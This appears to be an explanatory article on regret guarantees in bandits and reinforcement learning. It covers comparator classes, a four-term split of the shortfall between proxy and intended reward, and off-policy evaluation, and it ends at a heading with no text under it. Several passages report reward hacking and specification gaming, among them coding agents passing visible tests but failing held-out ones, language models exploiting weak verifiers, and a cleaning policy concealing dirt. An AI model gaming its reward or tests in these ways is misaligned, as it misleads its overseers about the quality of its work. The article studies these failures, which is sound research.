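# Comparator class and reward misspecification in regret guarantees

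## What a regret guarantee compares

In machine learning, a regret guarantee is a theorem that limits how much less reward a learning algorithm can earn, over a run of decisions, than the best decision rule in some chosen set. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, traces the subject back to 1933 and gives the design of ethical medical trials as its original application; websites now use the same methods to choose headlines, advertisements and prices. These guarantees are attractive because they can hold even when the learner starts out knowing almost nothing about its environment. But the theorem takes the set of rules and the reward as given, and someone has to choose both.

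### Bandits, contexts and states

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit. A learner has K actions and T rounds. In each round it picks one action and observes only that action's reward, usually scaled between 0 and 1. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payout rates. A doctor who gives each new patient one of several drugs, and sees only how that drug worked, faces a bandit problem.

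The learner doesn't see what reward the other actions would have given, so it has to use some rounds to try them. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives a two-action example of what can go wrong if it doesn't. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 2 gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. A greedy learner tries each action once and from then on picks whichever has the higher average so far. With probability 1/4, the first try of action 2 gives 0. The learner then never returns to action 2, and loses 1/4 per round on average for as long as it runs.

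In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some information, called the context, before it acts. For example, a doctor reads a patient's history before choosing a drug. No single drug is best for everyone, so the learner has to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed. "Always give drug X" is also a policy, though it ignores the context.

In both kinds of bandit, the doctor's treatment of one patient doesn't affect which patient arrives next. In a Markov decision process, the learner's action affects both the reward and the next state, which depends only on the current state, the action, and chance. For example, when a robot crosses a room, each motor command changes where the robot is when it issues the next one. Reinforcement learning is the study of learning in such processes.

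### The formula and the choices in it

Some problems simply pay more than others. A mediocre doctor with one excellent drug will cure more patients than a brilliant doctor with only poor ones, so the raw total is a bad measure of how well anyone has learned. The standard remedy, as Slivkins explains, is to compare the total with a benchmark. Regret is the total reward of the best policy in the comparator class minus the total reward of the learner, and the comparator class, written Π, is the set of policies against which one measures regret. If V̂(π) is the average reward per step under policy π, then

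Regret(T) = T × (largest V̂(π) among the policies π in Π) − (total reward of the learner over T rounds).

The choice of Π is the easiest to overlook, because many papers fix it in a line of notation. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, make it explicit: before defining regret they choose a "competitor class" of action sequences, and for most of their results that class contains only the sequences that repeat one action forever. (They also define policy regret, which scores each comparator on the history it would itself have produced.)

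A regret guarantee also depends on which reward is used. The proxy reward is the one the learner receives after each action and the theorem refers to, and V̂(π) is its average per step under policy π. It may not measure what the designers want. The intended reward does, and its average per step under π is V(π), which does not appear in the formula. In the stylised news site that Slivkins uses as a running example, the reward is 1 if the visitor clicks on the headline and 0 if not. V̂ and V are equal if the publisher wants clicks, but if the publisher wants well-informed readers, the two averages can rank the same headlines in opposite orders.

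Regret is summed over a horizon of T rounds, and the sum does not show when the losses occurred. The explore-first algorithm, for example, tries each action N times and then commits to the one with the best average. After N tries the averages are accurate to within roughly √(log T / N), so if the learner commits to the wrong one of two actions, the two must have been close, and the mistake adds at most about twice that amount to the regret each round. Total regret is therefore at most of order N + T√(log T / N). A larger N raises the first part and lowers the second, and balancing them gives regret of order T^(2/3) × (log T)^(1/3). This bound is respectable, but all the deliberate experimentation falls on the earliest patients, and Slivkins calls the algorithm's performance in that phase "terrible". Explore-first also needs to know T before it starts. A variant that spreads its experiments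 over the whole run has a bound of the same order at every round.

Finally, rewards are random, so regret differs from one run to the next. A bound in expectation limits the average regret over runs. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a million rounds, an expected regret of 1,000 could mean zero regret in 999 out of 1,000 runs and a regret of one million in the other. A high-probability bound limits regret to some figure with probability at least 1 − δ. If δ is 0.05, up to one run in twenty may exceed that figure, and the bound doesn't limit by how much. For a news site that runs the same algorithm on thousands of pages, the average may be all that matters. Someone who will deploy a system once, with serious consequences, has much more reason to want a high-probability bound and to check how small δ is.

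### Sublinear regret in numbers

Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that regret per round shrinks towards zero as T increases. If regret grows like √T, it is 1,000 after a million rounds, or 0.001 per round, and 10,000 after a hundred million, or 0.0001 per round. If it grows like T^(2/3), the explore-first rate without logarithms and constants, it is already 10,000 after a million rounds, or 0.01 per round. The greedy learner stuck on the worse action loses 0.25 per round however long it runs, so its regret is linear.

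Researchers also call an algorithm with sublinear regret a "no-regret" algorithm, a misleading name because its total regret may grow without limit. A single measurement of regret can't show that it is sublinear. A regret of 1,000 after a million rounds could come from a learner that falls short of the comparator by 0.001 in every round and never improves.

The bound on regret per round takes longer to become small in larger problems. For a bandit with K actions, Foster and Rakhlin give √(KT) as the best possible worst-case growth rate. With ten actions and a million rounds, that is about 3,200, or 0.003 per round. Markov decision processes are harder, and Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the corresponding rate as √(HSAT), where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. With 20 steps per episode, 1,000 states, 10 actions and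 a million steps in total, that is about 447,000, or 0.45 per step when the maximum possible loss per step is 1. Although the bound is sublinear, it is close to useless at that horizon. After ten billion steps, it falls below 0.005 per step.

### Fixed action, best in class, optimal

A learner's regret depends on which policy it is compared with. Suppose a clinic has two drugs and four equally common groups of patients, who are young or old and have or lack a certain blood marker. Among the young, drug X cures 90% of those with the marker and 30% of those without it, while drug Y cures 10% and 70%. Among the old, the two drugs' cure rates are swapped. Either drug, given to everyone, cures 50% of patients. The best policy that uses only age gives X to the young and Y to the old, and cures 60%. The optimal policy, which uses both age and the marker, cures 80%. If a learner treats a million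 patients and cures 59.9% of them, its regret, measured in cures, is −99,000 against the best single drug, 1,000 against the best age-based policy, and 201,000 against the optimal policy.

| Comparator | Cure rate of the comparator | Regret of the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed drug | 0.50 | −99,000 |
| Best policy that looks only at age | 0.60 | 1,000 |
| Optimal policy | 0.80 | 201,000 |

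Regret can be negative because the learner can use policies outside the comparator class. This learner uses age, so it beats every fixed drug. Its regret against the age-only policies is still 0.001 per round, which is an excellent result. Against the optimal policy, it has failed to cure 201,000 people whom the clinic could have cured. All three figures are correct, and an author who reports one of them has chosen what counts as doing well. The 200,000 cures that separate the last two rows are only one term in the full shortfall from what the designers want.

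The largest available class is not always the best choice. A larger class can only raise the benchmark, but it also gives the learner more to learn. *OSOM* (2019), which looks for a single algorithm that does well on both simple and contextual problems, notes that even the optimal policy in too simple a class may miss obvious patterns and earn very little, while too rich a class adds regret for no benefit. In contextual bandits, the added regret from a richer class is often modest. Foster and Rakhlin consider a learner that starts with a finite set F of candidate functions, each of which predicts the reward of every action in every context, and they give √(AT log|F|) as the best possible rate of this form for A actions. Going from a million candidates to a trillion doubles the logarithm, which multiplies the bound by only about 1.4.

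### Realizable and agnostic guarantees

That last bound compares the learner with the optimal policy, the strongest of the three comparators, and it requires an assumption. A guarantee is realizable if it assumes that the class contains the truth or the optimal policy, and agnostic if it does not. For Foster and Rakhlin, realizability means that one of the functions in F is the true average reward. Picking the action with the highest value under that function is optimal, so a learner whose estimates approach the function can compete with the optimal policy.

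In the clinic, a set of functions that predict cures from age alone does not contain the true function. This violates the premise of the guarantee against the 80% benchmark, so that guarantee no longer applies. An agnostic guarantee for the age-only policies would still hold, but its benchmark is 60%.

How often realizability holds in practice is a matter of judgement. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, call it "a fragile assumption that rarely holds in practice" and point to earlier results in which even mild departures from it invalidate the theoretical guarantee. They instead ask for a policy whose value is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within ε of the best in Π, whatever the optimal policy is. This criterion is closely related to a regret bound, but it scores only the final policy and does not count losses during learning.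 *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning with Low-Rank MDPs and Rich Observations* (2021) also aims to match the best policy in the class, however far the class is from the optimal policy.

Learning without realizability is much harder in Markov decision processes than in supervised learning, where the task is to label examples and the learner's choices do not affect its data. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agnostic theory of supervised learning as more or less complete, because a single measure of the richness of a class determines whether agnostic learning is possible. For Markov decision processes, Jia and colleagues restate a lower bound under which some policy classes require a number of samples of the order of the smallest of A^H, |Π| and S × A, divided by ε². With two actions and 50 steps, A^H is about 10^15, so if |Π| and S × A are larger still, no algorithm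 can learn such a class in a reasonable time. Positive results therefore need other assumptions in place of realizability, and the word "agnostic" does not tell a reader which ones. *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025), for example, does not assume realizability for the average loss of each action, but it does impose structure on the policy class and a condition that keeps the noise low.

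### A difference between two totals

Realizable or agnostic, regret is a difference, so it fixes neither the level of reward nor what the reward measures.

Regret is the difference between the best comparator's total reward and the learner's, so it doesn't show how high either reward is. A learner that averages 0.949 against a best comparator at 0.950 has regret of 1,000 after a million rounds, and so does a learner that averages 0.019 against a best comparator at 0.020. If the reward is the fraction of patients cured, the first learner cures about 95% of patients and the second about 2%. Under an agnostic guarantee, telling these cases apart requires finding out separately how good the best policy in the class is. Under realizability, the best comparator is optimal, but the optimal reward may itself be low.

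The bandit bounds above hold whatever the reward measures, as long as rewards lie in a known range and come from a fixed distribution for each action. Suppose the news site has an accurate headline that 3% of visitors click and a misleading one that 6% click, and that the comparator class consists of always showing one or the other. Each time the learner shows the accurate headline, it gets 0.03 fewer clicks on average than if it had shown the misleading one. If its regret after a million visitors is 1,000 clicks, it has shown the accurate headline about 33,000 times and the misleading one about 967,000 times. A better learner, with a regret of 100 clicks, would have shown the accurate headline about 3,300 times.

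## Splitting the shortfall into four terms

The designers of a learner care about its shortfall, which is the highest average intended reward any policy could earn minus the average the learner earns. Regret leaves out part of this because it uses the proxy reward and compares the learner only with policies in the comparator class. A few lines of algebra relate the shortfall to regret and show what else we need to know to judge how well the learner has done.

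### The derivation

The argument needs names for three policies and the learner.

- π* is the best policy of any kind under the intended reward.
- c is the best policy in the comparator class Π under the intended reward.
- ĉ is the best policy in Π under the proxy reward.
- a is the learner. Its behaviour may change from round to round, so V(a) and V̂(a) stand for its total intended and proxy reward, each divided by T.

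The shortfall is V(π*) − V(a). Subtracting V(c) and adding it back splits this in two:

V(π*) − V(a) = [V(π*) − V(c)] + [V(c) − V(a)].

The first bracket is the class gap, which is how much worse the best policy in the class is than the best policy of any kind. The second compares c with the learner under the intended reward, which the learner never sees. To bring in the proxy reward, subtract and add back both V̂(c) and V̂(a):

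V(c) − V(a) = [V(c) − V̂(c)] + [V̂(c) − V̂(a)] + [V̂(a) − V(a)].

Both lines are exact. The middle bracket is almost the regret per round, except that regret compares the learner with ĉ and not with c. Since c belongs to Π, and ĉ has the highest proxy reward in Π, V̂(c) is at most V̂(ĉ). Therefore

V̂(c) − V̂(a) ≤ V̂(ĉ) − V̂(a) = Regret(T) / T.

Putting the pieces together gives

V(π*) − V(a) ≤ [V(π*) − V(c)] + Regret(T) / T + [V(c) − V̂(c)] + [V̂(a) − V(a)].

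In words, the shortfall is at most the sum of four terms: the class gap, the regret per round under the proxy reward, the amount by which the proxy understates the comparator's true reward, and the amount by which it overstates the learner's.

A regret theorem bounds only the second term. Even if regret is sublinear, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the other three terms shrink as T grows. Assessing the class gap requires evidence about policies outside the class, and assessing the last two terms requires evidence about how the proxy reward relates to the intended one.

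The first two terms closely resemble errors studied in supervised learning. In slides for a New York University course, Rosenberg (2018) writes the excess risk of a trained predictor (its expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor) as a sum of three errors. Approximation error corresponds to the class gap. Estimation error comes from limited data, and optimisation error comes from a training algorithm that stops short of the best fit. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, by Bottou and Bousquet, had earlier added optimisation error to the tradeoff between the other two. None of the three errors accounts for a wrong choice of loss.

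That older tradeoff is between a class that is too simple and a class that takes too much data to search. *On Fisher Consistency of Surrogate Losses for Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2025) describes it for rules that choose a patient's treatment at each stage of care. When the reward is wrong, a larger class can have another drawback, which more data does not remove.

### Three contexts and three actions

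Suppose a learner faces a contextual bandit with three equally likely contexts, A, B and C, and three actions. The proxy reward equals the intended reward except for action 3 in context C, where the proxy is 1 and the intended reward is 0.

| Average reward | Context A | Context B | Context C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Action 3, intended | 0 | 0 | 0 |
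| Action 3, proxy | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The optimal policy plays action 1 in A and B and action 2 in C. It earns 0.8 in every context, so V(π*) = 0.8.

Suppose first that the comparator class contains only the three constant policies, each of which plays the same action in every context. Under the proxy reward, action 1 averages (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 0.6, action 2 averages 0.267 and action 3 averages 0.333. A zero-regret learner restricted to this class always plays action 1. The proxy and true rewards are equal for action 1, so the learner averages 0.6 on both, against a possible 0.8.

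Now let the class contain all 27 policies that pick an action for each context. In context C the proxy reward is 1 for action 3 and 0.8 for action 2, so a zero-regret learner plays action 1 in A and B and action 3 in C. Its average proxy reward is (0.8 + 0.8 + 1)/3 = 0.867, and its average intended reward is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0)/3 = 0.533.

| | Constant policies | All policies |
|---|---|---|
| Class gap, V(π*) − V(c) | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 |
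| Regret per round | 0 | 0 |
| Proxy underrates comparator, V(c) − V̂(c) | 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 |
| Proxy overrates learner, V̂(a) − V(a) | 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 | 0.867 − 0.533 = 0.333 |
| Bound (sum of the four terms) | 0.2 | 0.333 |
| Actual shortfall | 0.2 | 0.267 |

Enlarging the class raised the measured reward from 0.6 to 0.867 but lowered the true reward from 0.6 to 0.533. Regret was zero in both cases, so it did not reveal the decline. The only visible clue is that 0.867 exceeds 0.8, the highest true reward any policy can earn, and a designer would have to know that maximum to notice.

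The proxy contained the same error with both classes. A constant policy that plays action 3 to collect the false reward in context C must also play it in A and B, where it gets nothing, so it loses more than it gains by exploiting the error. The large class let the learner exploit the error without lowering its score.

The shortfall comes entirely from the class in the first column and entirely from the reward in the second. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, separate the same two sources for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then trains a language model against that reward model. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, which removes anything like the regret term, and they score a policy by its true reward minus a penalty for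 drifting from a reference policy. If the reward model can express the true reward but the policy class excludes the optimal policy, RLHF still finds the best policy in the class, so only the class gap remains. If the class includes the optimal policy but the reward model cannot express the true reward, RLHF falls short of the optimum in some environments.

They also tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, weakening either the policy or the reward model by freezing part of the network. They compared RLHF with direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to people's choices without a separate reward model. As the theory predicts, RLHF did better when the policy was weakened and worse when the reward model was.

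### Where the slack comes from

The derivation has only one inequality, the step that replaces V̂(c) with V̂(ĉ), so the bound always exceeds the shortfall by V̂(ĉ) − V̂(c). This is the difference in proxy value between the policy in the class that the proxy ranks highest and the one that is actually best. If the class contains only constant policies, both policies always choose action 1, so the bound equals the shortfall. If it contains all policies, the two proxy values are 0.867 and 0.8, so the bound is too high by 0.067.

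The second learner beats c on the proxy reward, so its regret against c is −0.067 per round. With that figure in place of zero, the terms add up to exactly 0.267. A regret theorem limits how far the learner can fall behind any policy in Π, including c, but it doesn't determine how far the learner will get ahead of c, so it can't supply the −0.067.

Scoring higher than c on the proxy is a bad sign here. A learner that played action 2 in context C would have regret of 0.067 per round but no shortfall. Rosenberg's slides describe something similar in supervised learning, where optimisation error can be negative because a predictor that fits the training data less well sometimes does better on new data.

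Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) prove the closest earlier result to this inequality in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*. Their decision-maker picks the option with the highest proxy value, and its loss is at most the sum of two terms. To get the first term, add how far each option falls short of the optimum to how much the proxy underestimates that option, then take the smallest total over all options. The second term is the proxy's largest overestimate of any option. The proof adds and subtracts proxy values as above, and the regret term is zero because the decision-maker maximises the proxy exactly.

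Their bound uses the largest overestimate the proxy makes for any option, while the four-term version uses the proxy's overestimate for the learner's choice. One can therefore state their bound before knowing what the learner will choose, but it can be much too cautious. If the options are the three constant policies, the learner picks the best of them and loses nothing, but the bound is still 0.333 because the proxy overrates "always play action 3" by that much.

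If the options are all 27 policies, however, the bound of Buckman and colleagues is exact. The first part is smallest when x is the policy with the highest proxy value, where it equals 0.8 − 0.867 = −0.067. The worst overestimate is 0.333, so the total is 0.267. Buckman and colleagues also show that the bound can't be improved in general. In their example, two options are worth 0 and 1, but both have a proxy value of 1. If the tie is broken in favour of the option worth 0, the loss and the bound are both 1.

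### When a larger class helps

A larger class can be safer than a smaller one. If we add every policy that chooses between actions 1 and 2 in each context to the three constant policies, the class has nine members, and the one with the highest proxy reward is the optimal policy. A zero-regret learner then earns 0.8 on both rewards, and all four terms are zero.

| Comparator class | Proxy reward | Intended reward |
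|---|---|---|
| 3 constant policies | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 9 policies, as above | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All 27 policies | 0.867 | 0.533 |

The proxy is the same in every row. The first enlargement adds the policy the designers want, and the second adds one that the proxy badly overrates.

A larger class can help even when the learner exploits the proxy's error. If action 3's true reward in context C were 0.5, the learner with all 27 policies would still choose it there and would average (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.5)/3 = 0.7, below the possible 0.8 but above the 0.6 from constant policies. The break-even value for action 3's true reward is 0.2, the reward for action 1 in context C. Now suppose the true reward stays at 0 but the proxy reward is 0.7 instead of 1. The proxy is still badly wrong about action 3, but action 2 now looks better in context C, so the learner chooses it and loses nothing.

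Experimental results are also mixed. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty proxy rewards in four simulated environments and trained policy networks of different sizes on them. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks got larger. In one traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was a short commute. Small networks learned to merge a car onto a highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which kept the highway traffic moving fast but left the car's passengers stuck.

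In the video game Riverraid, on the other hand, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks typically flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level. Because a larger network may also optimise better, these experiments don't isolate the effect of the class.

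In several more recent experiments with language models, larger or more capable models do better on the intended reward, but the error remains. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on tests they can see with their scores on held-out tests. The gap, which is roughly the fourth term, tends to be smaller for stronger models, but even the strongest have one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against a weak verifier, a model that checks answers against a list of criteria. All three reached similar proxy rewards, and a separate reference panel scored the larger ones higher. Yet among the criteria that the verifier newly credited during training, the share that the panel rejected rose by about 25 percentage points at every size. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a reward-hacking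 rate of 11.9% even for its best combination, a 32-billion-parameter model with an improved reward and clean data.

### Reading the two reward-error terms together

Adding 10 to every proxy reward changes neither the learner's regret nor the ranking of policies. But it lowers V(c) − V̂(c) by 10 and raises V̂(a) − V(a) by 10. Neither term means much alone unless the two rewards share a scale and a zero point. Their sum is

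[V(c) − V(a)] − [V̂(c) − V̂(a)],

which is the comparator's true advantage over the learner minus the advantage that the proxy shows. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), on learners that infer a reward from an expert's behaviour, defines reward error in this way, as a difference between value gaps. It also suits RLHF, where, as Shi and colleagues point out, people's choices between pairs of responses depend only on differences in reward.

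*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) compares two hand-coded cleaning policies over 20 random layouts. The "exploiter" conceals any dirt it stands on, and the "honest" policy carries dirt to a bin. Their average proxy rewards are nearly the same, 24.0 for the exploiter and 23.9 for the honest policy, but the exploiter's average true reward is 0.0 and the honest policy's is 3.6.

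If the class consists of these two policies and the learner is the exploiter, the regret is zero. This example omits the class gap because the optimal policy's reward is unknown. The third term is 3.6 − 23.9 = −20.3 and the fourth is 24.0 − 0.0 = 24.0. Both look absurd individually, but their sum, 3.7, is a sensible bound on the actual loss of 3.6. The slack of 0.1 is again the amount by which the exploiter's proxy reward exceeds the other policy's.

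A learner that copied the honest policy would have a regret of 0.1 per episode, or 0.4% of the score. Any regret bound looser than that permits either behaviour, so the outcome depends on aspects of training that the bound does not cover. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training against a fixed pass-or-fail verifier favours hacked responses over correct ones that earn the same reward.

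In the three-context example, the third term was always zero because the proxy never underrated c. Suppose instead the proxy is correct for action 3 but gives 0 for action 2 in context C. With all policies in the class, the learner plays action 1 everywhere and earns 0.6 on both rewards. The optimal policy still earns 0.8 on the actual reward but 0.533 on the proxy, so the third term is 0.267, the fourth is zero, and the actual shortfall is 0.2.

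Overrating an option is more dangerous than underrating one, though. Buckman and colleagues explain that underestimates do little harm as long as the proxy is roughly right about at least one good option. But a single large overestimate can lead the learner to choose a bad one.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, give a statistical reason why the learner's term is also harder to control when the reward is estimated from data. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the data contain one try of each, with noise of standard deviation 1. The estimate for an action named in advance is right on average, but the learner picks the action with the highest estimate, and the highest of ten such estimates averages about 1.54. The learner loses nothing here because all the actions are equal, but it does lose when a bad action with few tries gets a lucky estimate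 that exceeds a good action's.

For the same reason, a large fourth term does not necessarily mean large harm. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model to write explanations for 150 steps against a deliberately degraded verifier, while an exact verifier measured the true reward of the same outputs. At the end of training, the degraded verifier's score was 0.940 and the true reward was 0.667, an overestimate of 0.273. The true reward had started at 0.731, so training lowered it by 0.064.

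Estimation errors of this kind can shrink with more data. *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (Li and Tsuchiya, 2026) studies a learner that observes losses only for the states and actions it visits and has to estimate the rest. The proof splits regret into the learner's estimation error, the regret on the estimated losses, and the comparator's estimation error. Each part grows roughly like √T, so its average per episode goes to zero as T increases. The estimation errors shrink because the learner builds its estimates from the true losses. In the three-context example, more data doesn't correct the proxy's error, because the proxy gives 1 for action 3 in context C no matter how often the learner tries it.

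## Finding out how good the best policy in the class is

A regret theorem doesn't bound the class gap, V(π*) − V(c), which is the first of the four terms. A designer can still learn a good deal about it from the learner's own record, then from policies outside the class, and finally by enlarging the class. These checks are simplest when the proxy reward is correct. When it isn't, they measure V̂ instead of V. In the three-context example, they would put the best policy's value at 0.867, although no policy has a true value above 0.8.

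### A cap from the learner's own record

The best comparator's total reward equals the learner's total plus its regret. If a theorem limits the regret, then

value of the best policy in the class ≤ learner's average reward + regret bound per round + sampling error.

The clinic's learner cured 59.9% of a million patients, and the comparator class is the four policies that look only at age. Suppose its algorithm has a regret bound of 2,400 cures, or 0.0024 per patient. The bound must hold with high probability, because a bound on expected regret would not be enough for a single run. Luck could account for another 0.001 or so at 95% confidence, so no age-based policy cures more than about 60.3% of patients. The true figure for the best one is 60%, so the clinic has a close upper bound without having tried anything outside the class.

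The cap is loose in short runs. After 10,000 patients, the regret bound would be about 2.4 percentage points per patient and the sampling error about 1.2 points, so the cap would be 3.6 points above the learner's cure rate. After 100 patients, the regret bound alone would add more than 23 points.

Therefore, if an algorithm has proven low regret but still earns low reward, every policy in the class is weak, and a better algorithm for the same class would not help much. There may be no better policy outside the class either, because the disease may be hard to cure.

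In *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL*, Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues (2020) use the same inequality to detect false regret bounds. They run several learners side by side, each with a presumed bound on its regret against the best policy of any kind. No learner can beat that policy on average, so each learner's average reward, minus the sampling error, gives a floor for the optimal value. Each presumed bound, if true, also gives a ceiling for that value. When one learner's ceiling is below another's floor, the first learner's bound must be false, and the algorithm drops it.

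In one of their cases, a learner has a restricted policy class. Its regret grows like √T if the class contains the optimal policy and linearly if it does not, so the test detects a class gap. If a second learner at the clinic also reads the blood marker and cures 79% of patients, the best age-based policy must fall at least 18 percentage points short of the optimum. The test needs a better learner for comparison, though, so it would miss the gap if every learner ignored the marker.

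### Estimating the best value early

Getting a tight cap on the best policy's value takes a long run, and the designers may want to know sooner how good that policy is. *Estimating Optimal Policy Value in General Linear Contextual Bandits* (Lee, Kong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of software that learns which educational activities to offer each student. If even the best policy would teach students little, the designers could stop early and write new activities.

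In *Sublinear Optimal Policy Value Estimation in Contextual Bandits*, Kong, Valiant and Brunskill (2019) showed that one can sometimes estimate the best policy's value from too little data to find the policy itself. They assume a context consists of d numerical features and each action's average reward is a linear function of them, with unknown weights. Learning the weights takes at least d samples. But if the features follow a Gaussian distribution with known covariance, the average rewards of the K actions in a random context are also jointly Gaussian. The value of always taking the best action then depends only on the means, variances and covariances of those K quantities.

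Each variance or covariance is a single number, and every pair of samples gives a separate rough estimate of it. Because n samples form about n²/2 pairs, the number of samples needed per action grows only like √d, which is 100 when there are d = 10,000 features. The method also gave accurate estimates quickly on real data about joke recommendations and cancer drug doses.

The shortcut may not help in an ordinary bandit without features, where Lee and colleagues prove that estimating the best value to within ε can take on the order of K/ε² samples, no fewer than finding a good action. For linear rewards and more general contexts, they give a practical method that estimates an upper bound on the best value, again with a number of samples that grows like √d. An upper bound is enough to reject a set of features and actions, but it covers only policies that use those features, so it can't be used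 to estimate what the clinic would gain from a blood marker that nobody recorded.

### Comparing with policies outside the class

Any policy outside the class whose value is known gives a lower bound on the class gap. Suppose specialists who order the blood test cure 75% of similar patients. Since no age-based policy cures more than 60.3%, the class gap is at least 14.7 points. The true gap is larger, at 20 points, because the specialists' policy is not optimal. If they had cured only 55%, the clinic would have learned little, since some other policy might still do much better. The patients also have to be comparable, because specialists who see milder cases will look better than they are.

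An upper bound on the shortfall is harder to get unless the learner already scores close to the maximum. If it cures 95% of patients, no policy can do better by more than 5 percentage points.

Running an outside policy can be expensive or dangerous, but off-policy evaluation can estimate its value without running it, from records of decisions that someone else made. The basic method, inverse propensity weighting, keeps the records in which the outside policy would have chosen the recorded action. It divides the reward in each by the probability that the original decision-maker would choose that action, adds up the results, and divides by the total number of records, including those it dropped.

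Suppose the clinic's records cover 1,000 patients, to whom doctors gave drug X with probability 0.8 and drug Y with probability 0.2. The policy that uses both age and the marker recommends X for 500 of them. About 400 of those patients got X, and 320 of them recovered. The policy recommends Y for the other 500, of whom about 100 got Y, and 80 of them recovered. The estimate is (320/0.8 + 80/0.2)/1,000 = 0.8, which is the policy's true cure rate, although nobody has followed the policy.

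*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) states the two conditions this method needs. First, every patient must have had a reasonable chance of getting either treatment. If doctors gave Y to only one patient in a thousand, each such patient would count a thousand times, and the estimate would be very noisy. Second, the doctors' choices must have depended only on recorded information. If they reserved Y for patients who looked strong and did not write that down, the estimate for Y would be too high because stronger patients got it.

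When the doctors' probabilities are unknown, the clinic has to estimate them. A doubly robust estimate combines these estimated probabilities with a second model, which predicts the outcome of each treatment. To evaluate a treatment, it starts from the predicted outcome and, for patients who got that treatment, adds the prediction error divided by the estimated probability. The remaining bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so if one model is mediocre, a good version of the other can make up for it.

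A class gap may also be accepted deliberately. Sawarni and colleagues mention decision trees of depth three, which a hospital might prefer because people can follow them. By evaluating a more complex rule on the same records, the hospital can estimate how many more patients would be cured without the limit on depth. It should choose the complex rule using one half of the records and evaluate it on the other, because the highest of many estimates tends to be too high.

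### What a larger class costs

If these checks reveal a large gap, the obvious remedy is a larger class. In a contextual bandit, enlarging the class can add surprisingly little to the regret bound. EXP4 keeps a weight for each of N policies. In each round, it adds up the weights of the policies that recommend each action, picks an action at random in proportion to those totals, and observes the reward. It then uses inverse propensity weighting again to estimate how each policy would have done, and shifts weight towards the policies with better estimates.

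EXP4's expected regret is at most √(2TK ln N), as *Information-Theoretic Regret Bounds for Bandits with Fixed Expert Advice* (2023) notes. The bound is agnostic and holds even if an adversary picks the rewards. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) attributes the factor √(ln N) to choosing among N policies and the factor √K to the noise in their estimated losses. *Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees* (2010) gives a variant of EXP4 whose regret has the same order with high probability.

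With 10 actions and a million rounds, the bound is about 11,750 for 1,000 policies, or 0.012 per round. For 10^12 policies, it is about 23,500, or 0.024 per round. The bound again grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of policies, so making the class a billion times larger only doubles the bound here. It grows this slowly because the reward observed for an action is evidence about every policy that recommended it. An algorithm that treated each policy as a separate slot machine would have regret of order √(TN), which for 10^12 policies exceeds the total reward available.

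At the clinic, four policies use only age and 16 use both age and the marker. With two drugs and a million patients, switching to the larger class raises the regret bound from about 2,400 cures to about 3,300. This adds at most 0.001 per patient to the bound, while the best policy in the larger class has a cure rate 20 percentage points higher.

When the gain is smaller, the answer depends on the horizon. Suppose the best of 1,000 policies earns 0.60 per round, the best of 10^12 earns 0.63, and there are 10 actions. Subtracting EXP4's per-round regret bound from each of these rewards gives the average reward it guarantees in expectation.

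| Rounds | Guarantee with 1,000 policies | Guarantee with 10^12 policies |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.482 | 0.395 |
| 100,000 | 0.563 | 0.556 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.588 | 0.606 |

The larger class has the better guarantee only after about 154,000 rounds. These are worst-case figures, and a real learner may do better with either class. But Slivkins gives a lower bound of order √(TK log N / log K), so no algorithm can improve the general bound by much. The bound can be smaller for particular classes. *Information-Theoretic Regret Bounds for Bandits with Fixed Expert Advice* replaces K in the formula with a number that is smaller when the policies often agree.

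Computation is a more serious obstacle. EXP4 updates a weight for each of the N policies, so its running time grows with N rather than ln N, and Slivkins calls it prohibitively slow in practice. Designers may also deliberately keep a class narrow to protect against a wrong reward.

### Why sequences of actions cost more

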